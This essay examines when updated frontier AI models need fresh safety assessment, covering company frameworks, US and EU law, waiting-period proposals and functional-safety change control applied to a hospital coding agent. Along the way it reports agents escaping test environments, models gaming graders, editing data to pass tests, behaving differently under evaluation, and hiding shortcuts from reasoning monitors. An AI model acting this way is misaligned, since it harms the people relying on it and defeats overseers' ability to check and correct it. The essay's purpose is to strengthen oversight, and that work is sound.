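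The fixed reference point prevented small increases from adding up unnoticed. If Anthropic fully assessed one model and then released a second with three times its effective compute, the second would be exempt. A third with 1.5 times the effective compute of the second would need the full assessment, because it would have 4.5 times that of the first.

The August 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's published report on the model's testing and safeguards, shows how the exemption worked. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 only 75 days earlier, and said it did not repeat the comprehensive assessment because the new model was not "notably more capable" under the policy's two limits. It therefore kept the earlier safety level and its safeguards, and published a short addendum with a reduced set of new tests.

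This is a reasonable way to reuse evidence about dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, because a model that is only slightly more capable is unlikely to have gained them. It is weaker for evidence about behavior, which can change without a notable gain in capability. For example, Betley and colleagues' fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o behave maliciously without making it notably more capable. The reduced set of tests for Opus 4.1 included some on behavior, but the two limits would not have required them.

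The third version of the policy, from February 2026, relies on risk reports planned for every three to six months. This schedule does not depend on anyone's estimate of capability, but a developer may update its models several times between reports.

Google DeepMind now relies on judgement rather than fixed numerical intervals to decide when to reassess an updated model. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the September 2025 version, it assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and later versions of that model only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. An update that changes how the model behaves without making it more capable could be exempt.

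### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets High and Critical capability thresholds. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Astra was the first model to reach the higher threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) designates it Critical for cybersecurity because, given suitable tools, it can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), OpenAI made it harder for Astra to comply with harmful hacking requests and planned to monitor it for signs that it had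 broken through its safeguards. An OpenAI vice president warned that the measures might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

Thresholds can also become outdated. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers the original version of its framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. A company that revises its framework may therefore have to review models it has already released, even if it has not changed them.

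The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It has the most detailed rules on updates. For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI updates its report on a model's safety after a new risk assessment if the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". It gives three examples:

- Further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities.
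- New uses or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk.
- A serious incident occurs.

The second example matters because it covers changes to tools, which do not alter the model's weights. OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. If the record is specific, engineers can check each planned update against it.

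There is also a time trigger. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

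The second exemption could leave an old model without an updated report for a long time. Suppose a review is due on 1 June and the company plans to release a more capable model on 20 June. The company can skip the update, even though customers may keep using the old model for another year. The exemption makes sense if the new model replaces the old one quickly, since an updated report would soon be useless.

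Under its framework, OpenAI also "may from time to time" run what it calls lighter-touch evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed. These help it decide whether to add safeguards or update the report. The wording does not guarantee that every update gets even the lighter tests.

OpenAI treats uncertain results more cautiously. It regards a single round of capability testing as a lower bound, because better prompting or tools may bring out abilities that testers missed. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. A developer that applied this principle strictly after an update would have to show that the new version stayed below the threshold, rather than rely on a lack of evidence that it had crossed.

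### OpenAI's safety cases and reviews between stages

Much of the risk from a new model arises before release, while it is still in training or available only to the company's staff. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since extended its reviews to these earlier stages.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the process into three stages. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes the stages in detail.

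| Stage | Use of the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Everyday work by staff, outside the isolated environment | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

Alignment here means getting the model itself to behave as its developers intend, and classifiers are a type of safety filter. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or decide not to release the model.

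OpenAI says the risk changes greatly when its staff start using a model. The same weights that ran in isolation can now reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. The review before staff get access includes tests for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. OpenAI also recreates recorded sessions from its coding assistant, Codex, to measure how the new model tends to behave. These replays have the same weakness as replayed driving recordings, because a model that acts differently from its predecessor soon reaches situations the recording doesn't cover.

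Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations, uses an automated system to attack the model's safeguards, and publishes the results in a system card. Its most capable models also undergo outside testing. The company also reviews alerts from internal use to check whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed.

Releasing a model to staff first can reveal problems that the tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited staff use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations based on those failures. This is good evidence for releasing a model in stages. It also means that a successful review before staff use shows only that the model passed the tests OpenAI had at the time.

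Isolation can also fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training exploited a network configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. It now has a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but somebody still has to decide to give the order.

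OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Training, and not only release, would then depend on a current argument that the risk is acceptable.

The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. If a more capable model can act in ways its predecessor could not, some claims in the old safety case will be incomplete, and developers will not be able to identify them from better scores on the old tests.

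The independence of these reviews is open to question. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. These requests suggest that oversight is more than a formality, but everyone involved in the decisions belongs to OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it.

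### US state laws on changed models

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A model pretrained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is below the limit, but becomes a frontier model if the developer uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning.

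The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified". A developer could reasonably apply the term to a long run of additional reinforcement learning and exclude a change to the system prompt. Cases in between are harder, such as light fine-tuning that affects the model's behavior. A developer that judges such a change insubstantial publishes no new report, so outsiders may never learn that it made this judgment.

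New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law and also covers new and substantially modified models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's law, regardless of how they had judged the update that led to the incident.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Model updates do not trigger additional audits, so a developer that releases a major version every two months would release about six between audits. An auditor could still check whether the developer had followed its own rules for each version, if the developer kept adequate records.

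### When the EU treats an update as the same model

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's life cycle begins with its main pretraining run, and any later development by the same provider, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. A developer can therefore retrain a model many times without legally creating a new one, but it must keep the existing model's documentation and risk assessment up to date.

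A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning this model with 10²² operations uses a thousandth of that, so it generally would not make the company a provider.

The computing power used for an update is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much the update changes a model's behaviour. For example, fine-tuning on a small dataset can cause emergent misalignment. The compute threshold makes more sense as a way to spare thousands of small businesses the duties of a model provider.

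Providers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories submit a model report to the Commission's AI Office for the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk". They must update the report when they have reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples of changes that can increase a model's capabilities include further post-training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must complete the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed model.

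This is the strictest of the current rules on updates because it can delay a release. But it applies only once the developer concludes that the change materially undermines the old justification. The lighter tests matter because a developer that tests too little may not discover that it needs a full assessment.

The Code also requires updated reports on the most capable models at least every six months, with exemptions like those in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's first exemption applies if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, whereas the Code also refers to propensities (what the model tends to do) and affordances (what its tools and permissions let it do). A model that became more deceptive but no more capable would qualify for the exemption under OpenAI's wording, but not under the Code's.

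The "similarly safe or safer" test is the Code's main way of reusing evidence. It lets a developer rely on a reference model's existing full risk assessment only if the developer finds no materially different risk scenarios for the new model, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on lighter benchmarks of dangerous abilities, and the developer knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk. An update that makes a model better at programming may fail the test if it also makes the model better at hacking.

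### Proposals for waiting periods and outside testing

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines US legislation that would take some of these decisions away from developers. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does propose risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of frontier development.

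Several of these proposals would tie reassessment to particular events. Under the proposal described in the newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026), developers would have to assess risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use. The government or licensed outside testers would examine the models and could block internal training as well as releases. Developers would also need matching gains in safety and security before their models could cross certain capability thresholds.

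The speed limit is a new kind of trigger. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models at an accelerating rate. It would also give researchers time to look for faults in the new model before it influenced its successor. The wait would not apply to minor updates, and by itself it would not delay a release to customers.

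Anthropic has experimentally adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest and paused the general release of new frontier models. If a company produced a major model every five months, as with Claude Fable 5 and 5.2, a 14-day wait would take up about 9% of the interval and a 60-day wait about 39%.

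David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a yearly outside assessment costs $2 million per model, a company with one model pays $2 million a year, while a supplier that fine-tunes 200 models for its customers pays $400 million.

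The objection is strong against a rule covering every fine-tuned model, but Amodei's plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh. One drawback is that the plan leaves out the supplier's 200 models. VandeHei and Allen point out that AI safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly those that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain.

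Other critics consider the wait too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate and argues that companies need to stop rather than slow down slightly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a mathematical model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, whereas Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain an extra year or two. The delays were short because researchers kept working with the best AI model already in use, which was only slightly less capable than the new one.

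Those figures depend on one model of future progress, and they measure how much the wait slows AI development. The wait's value for assurance also depends on what testers can do in that time. OpenAI paused its training runs in September and restarted them with new safeguards less than three weeks later, so even a short wait can be useful when engineers already know what is wrong. Finding an unknown fault may take much longer, and waiting a fixed number of days gives no assurance that engineers have found it.

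## Applying functional safety change control to frontier models

No standard requires the developer of a frontier model to follow the modification procedure in IEC 61508, but applying it to a single update helps show which steps carry over. Suppose a developer supplies a group of hospitals with a coding agent, a frontier model that reads and edits code and runs commands without anyone approving each step. The agent maintains the software that stores patients' allergy records. The developer has trained the model further, by reinforcement learning on longer programming tasks, and wants to replace the version in service. The system prompt, tools and permissions stay the same.

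| Step | What exists | What developers could build | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and safety function | Threat models for catastrophes | A hazard log that includes ordinary accidents | An agreed list of hazards for a general-purpose model |
| Target | Capability thresholds | Failure rates for specific, countable events | A SIL for a whole model |
| Change request | Version names and system cards | One record of the whole deployed system | Nothing essential |
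| Impact analysis | Early research on how training stages affect behaviour | A list of side effects to expect from each training change | Tracing a change to the decisions it affects |
| Reverification | Benchmarks and replayed sessions | Repeated paired tests of both versions | A useful measure of test coverage |
| Revalidation | Staff trials and staged release | Trials in a full copy of the customer's system | Grounds to assume that a model acts in service as it did in tests |
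| Independent assessment | Outside testers | Assessors with access to training records | A standard to assess against |

### The hazard, the safety function and the target

An agent that cannot get a failing test to pass might edit patients' live allergy records to make it pass. A nurse could then give penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it, so the edit is a hazardous event as IEC 61508 defines the term. The matching safety function blocks any change to live records unless a person has approved it.

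Frontier developers already do something similar. Feakins and colleagues equate hazardous events with what AI safety researchers call threat models, but most of those concern catastrophes. One influential definition they cite sets the threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal is a hazard only when the consequences are that large. The altered allergy record would fall far below that threshold, but the same training fault could later cause much worse harm. A hazard log, which lists each hazard and the actions taken against it, could record both.

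The safety function for the records is easy to write because live data and test data are clearly distinct. "Write no harmful code" is much harder to turn into a requirement. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that a vague specification can undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because the safety function depends on the specification.

Suppose the hospitals run 1,000 agent sessions a day and will accept one unapproved change to live records in 10,000 days (about 27 years), which is a limit of 10⁻⁷ per session. Under the 3/p rule, demonstrating that the new version meets this limit would take 30 million sessions without one, or 82 years of normal use. If ordinary access controls stop all but one in 10,000 attempts, the model can attempt such a change once in 1,000 sessions and still meet the limit. Supporting that lower requirement takes 3,000 sessions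 without an attempt, or three days of normal use. The access-control figure is the weak point, because a single wrongly configured account lets every attempt through.

Nobody can count catastrophic failures in this way. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of treating a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷ or more as unacceptable for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Demonstrating a probability below that threshold from operation alone would take 30 million years of service. Feakins and colleagues add that the usual method of multiplying probability by severity fails for human extinction, because even a negligible probability gives an unlimited risk. They turn to the British principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, which avoids this calculation but leaves the developer to judge what is practicable.

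Feakins and colleagues also see the developers' capability and safety levels as a potential counterpart to SILs. The resemblance is only partial, because a SIL specifies how reliably a protection must work, whereas a capability threshold marks how dangerous a model has become without specifying how reliable its safeguards must then be.

### Why the agent probably belongs in Class III

The coding agent is not formally part of any safety function, so usage level A1 in TR 5469 does not apply to it. But if only its training prevents it from editing live records, that training is serving as a safety function. Because the agent also chooses every command itself, its use then resembles level A1.

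The coding agent's technology class depends on whether developers can find methods for each property the system needs. TR 5469 suggests making a function complete through an extremely detailed specification, coverage of the whole environment (for example through training data), or both. The maker of a hand detector can attempt full coverage because the detector only monitors the small opening of a guillotine. The coding agent's developers can't, since it will work on programs that nobody has written yet. TR 5469's chapter on verification and validation doesn't help either, because at levels A1 to C it covers only Class II.

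Under these definitions, the agent is probably Class III, in which case TR 5469 contains no method for level A1. A developer could argue that research since 2024 has moved such agents into Class II, but would have to name the methods for each property. Testing is the most obvious method, but it has developed a problem, described below.

Narrow use is a good reason to choose a lower class. If the hospitals used the same model only to mark bug reports as urgent or not urgent, it would have two possible outputs, and the developer could test it on thousands of labelled reports. TR 5469 allows for this, since it recognises that the same methods can be more effective in one application than in another. Buhl and colleagues also expect that some safety cases may have to cover specific applications instead of general release. However, the hospitals are paying for an agent that can do almost anything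 on a computer, and each restriction that makes it easier to assess also makes it less valuable to them.

It helps less to argue that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, which Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument. This kind of argument suits hazards that take rare skill, such as designing a biological weapon, but not overwriting a database, which any agent that can run commands can do. Buhl and colleagues also expect inability arguments to become less central as models become more capable. An inability argument for cybersecurity already no longer holds for OpenAI's Astra.

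External safeguards lower the usage level but do not change the class, as with the light beams for the guillotine's network. A Class III agent would need level D, so the developer would have to show that the access controls hold whatever the agent does. This is harder to show for a more capable version. OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment in July 2026. An update that makes the hospital agent better at programming may also make it better at getting around a barrier that was adequate for the old version.

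Some decisions have no workable supervisor, and TR 5469 gives highly complex decisions and newly learned behaviours as examples. A permission check that can distinguish a live record from a test copy cannot find a dosage error in 3,000 lines of new code. The developer therefore has to classify the agent separately for each hazard. The agent may reach level D for edits to live records but stay at A1 for errors in the code it writes, unless somebody checks that code before the hospitals use it.

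### Filing the change and analysing its impact

The change request is the easiest step to apply to frontier models. It identifies the old and new weights, the reason for the update and the hazards the update may affect. The supporting configuration record also has to cover the rest of the deployed system, including the system prompt and routing.

Buhl and colleagues propose that each safety case specify which changes it covers and which require an updated case. Their sketch allows for one year of expected progress in prompting and supporting software, and for additional training of up to 10% of the pretraining compute. If either the progress or the training exceeds its allowance, the developer has to prepare a new case.

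This rule adds small updates together, as Anthropic's former limit on effective compute did. It would still miss emergent misalignment after light fine-tuning, so the developer also needs triggers based on behaviour.

The procedure loses most of its effectiveness at impact analysis. The braking engineers could list the parts of their controller that a change left unaffected, but nobody can do this for a language model. Researchers have, however, begun to link kinds of training to kinds of behaviour. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, from a team at Google DeepMind, attributes those properties to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. If the same is true of the hospital agent, a change to that stage needs a wider set of safety tests than a change elsewhere.

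More reinforcement learning can still be harmful. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports experiments in which training for capability also taught models to exploit flaws in their tasks. The models did the same in new tasks, and did so more often as their real capabilities improved.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) may offer a more quantitative method. It introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. A developer could use such results to list the likely side effects before training starts. For the hospital agent, the list would include edits to tests, data and permissions, because longer tasks give more chances to pass a test by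 a shortcut. This is closer to a hazard analysis than to tracing, and the developer still has to test behaviour not on the list.

### Retesting the agent

Paired comparison works for agents if both versions start from the same point in a copy of the hospital's system and act freely from there, instead of replaying old sessions. Suppose the developer runs each version ten times on each of 2,000 tasks. The old version edits protected data at least once in 30 of the tasks, and the new version in 18. The total is lower, but if the old version never edited protected data in seven of those 18 tasks, engineers should examine those seven before release.

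Conventional measures of test coverage do not work for neural networks. For conventional software, engineers can check that their tests have executed a required share of the code. The program that runs a neural network would reach nearly full coverage on its first task, even though its performance on other tasks had not been tested. TR 5469 explains that tests of ordinary software are efficient because the program's structure roughly matches the problem's, and most systems that learn from data lack this match.

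Revalidation then tests the complete product, which combines the new weights with the hospitals' tools, permissions and data formats. The tests run first in the copy and later at one hospital. Developers already release models in stages, so this step depends more on following existing practice carefully than on developing new methods. It is harder to determine whether an agent that behaves well in all these trials will behave the same way afterwards.

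### When a model behaves differently under test

A brake controller does not normally behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, but programmers had added that function deliberately, and investigators could find it in the software. Training can cause a model to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

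Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied models that act on what they have learned about their grader, the program or model that scores their answers. In one example, they asked a version of a model from late in training for a random odd number, and it answered 4 when a stray block of data suggested that the grader rewarded even numbers.

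To measure the tendency, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. According to one set of documents, the grader rewards a particular coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other set reverses the two preferences. Neither copy can satisfy both sides, so the difference between them indicates which side the model favours:

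grader gap = share of answers in the style when the grader prefers it − share when the grader prefers the opposite

If the shares were 70% and 20%, for instance, the gap would be 50 percentage points.

In one training run of OpenAI's o3, the gap tended to grow from early checkpoints (saved copies of the model) to late ones. It stayed near zero in comparisons that left the grader out. Honesty followed the same pattern. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish the task without it. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader's preferences, but the early checkpoint's behaviour depended on this only slightly.

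The method passed a check on a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a second model with a weaker tendency to cheat, as Redwood expected. But the o3 run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the result does not establish that models on sale behave this way. The fine-tuning also changes the model it is meant to measure.

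A model that behaves differently when it detects signs of grading undermines the 3/p rule's assumption that tests represent service. Suppose an agent oversteps its permissions in one in 10,000 sessions when it detects such signs and in one in 100 when it does not. If it detects none in a tenth of hospital sessions, its overall rate in service is about 1.1 in 1,000, eleven times the tested rate. Running more of the same tests would measure the tested rate more precisely but would not reveal the higher rate in service.

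A developer can use evidence that is less open to this problem. Shadow operation on real work is harder for a model to recognise as a test, though perhaps not impossible. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints during training, which could show a growing gap before the final model learns to pass every test. Developers have also begun to look for the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of whether the model recognises evaluations and deliberately underperforms in them.

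*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging if it results from better training, but a model would also cheat less if it had learned that its grader penalises cheating. The hospital agent's developer should therefore measure the grader gap for both versions before counting a lower cheating score as an improvement in safety.

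### When training spoils the monitoring

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this reasoning for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning too. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of the run, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

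Under the formula for supervisors, the rate of undetected shortcuts roughly quadruples (1.26 × 3.25) if unsafe outputs rise by 26% and the monitor's chance of missing one rises from 11.2% to 36.4%. An engineer who looked only at the wording of the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

The run was small and was not part of any production model, so these figures are not an estimate for Gemini. The penalty's access to the reasoning fairly clearly caused the change, because mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without that access. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

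Penalizing only a model's final answers may still lead it to leave things out of its reasoning. The early research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes models in toy environments that received a penalty when their final answers admitted a form of cheating. The penalty did not apply to their reasoning, but they stopped mentioning the cheating there too.

Functional safety would class this as a common cause failure, since one cause has made the agent more dangerous and its monitor less effective. Engineers do not expect new control software in a conventional machine to make the light beams worse at detecting hands, but retraining a frontier model can weaken its monitors. Engineers therefore have to list every monitor among the affected items in the impact analysis and check whether the new training rewards the model for giving that monitor less to detect. Google could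 measure how much less effective its monitor had become because it had a second source of evidence, the solutions. Before relying on the old monitor, the hospital agent's developer could do the same by comparing each version's reasoning with the record of files it changed.

### The dispute over frontier safety cases

Developers have to use all these results to argue that the new version is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues want them to write this argument as a safety case, with the system presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing. They consider this better suited to frontier AI than detailed rules, because experts do not yet know which precise measures work, rules go out of date quickly, and developers have most of the expertise. They acknowledge that reviews take a lot of skilled work and depend on judgement, so a weak case may pass. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical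 evidence that safety cases are effective, although most practitioners think they are.

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases for frontier models but object to how AI researchers have applied them. In their view, most frontier safety cases try to justify a finished model by reporting that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests are only one part of the argument for their safety. The success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to adopt the frontier version if it leaves out the methods that made them work.

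They would add hazard logs, a record of who accepted each remaining risk, industry standards comparable to SILs, and arguments that run from early design to retirement. Their example covers two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, it separates the controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. With such an argument, developers who gave the hospital agent extra training would have to revisit the development part as well as the test results. The criticism applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues, who also describe the safety case as a living document that developers begin during design.

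Others doubt that the method is worth importing, and Feakins and colleagues discuss two of their criticisms. Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues fear that developers may stop testing once they have one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections describe bad safety cases, because established practice requires evidence throughout a system's life.

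That reply is right about the standards but less reassuring about frequent updates. A team with a release due next week will be tempted to edit last month's argument until it fits the new model, and the result may look as thorough as an argument someone has rethought. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues also doubt that many of their field's quantitative methods will work on frontier models, so safety cases for these models may lack part of what made them credible in other industries.

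### What transfers best

The most useful parts of change control do not require anyone to understand the model's weights. Configuration control comes first, because every other step depends on knowing which system produced which evidence. For the hospital agent, each test result and each session in service should carry an identifier for the complete configuration, including any changes the hospitals make. If a hospital gives the agent access to a new database, the developer needs to know that earlier test results no longer apply to that installation.

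Triggers for a full reassessment work best when the developer sets them before it has a new model to sell. Besides the compute allowance, the hospital agent's triggers might include any new tool or permission, any confirmed edit to live records, or a rise in the share of shortcuts it leaves out of its reasoning. The developer should also compare each version with the last fully assessed one, as in a change plan for a medical device. Current company frameworks and laws contain some triggers but leave most of this to the developer's judgement.

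Keeping an old version for rollback takes little effort and protects against a faulty update, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o showed. Restoring an agent's old weights does not undo what the agent did with the new ones, so the hospitals also need a backup of the records and a log of every change. The developer has to keep the old version compatible with current tools and continue testing it against newly discovered attacks.

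Paired comparison of the old and retrained versions works well for frontier models because it does not need a complete specification. But if both versions have learned to give answers that the grader scores highly even when they are wrong, they may agree on every test, and the comparison would miss the problem.

Independent assessment of frontier models has begun. Google's report describes external testing for several kinds of misuse, and Apollo Research has announced a pilot of evaluations from inside OpenAI. For the hospital agent, an assessor from a separate organisation, as IEC 61508 requires at SIL 4, would need the change record, the training checkpoints and enough computing power to repeat selected tests. The finished model and a set of good scores would not be enough, because reward-seeking can produce both. Such an assessor has no standard that sets requirements for a general-purpose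 model. Feakins and colleagues count the missing requirements among the most significant obstacles to frontier safety cases. Without them, an assessor can confirm that the developer followed its own triggers and reported its results accurately, but has no agreed basis for deciding whether the agent is safe enough for the hospitals to use.
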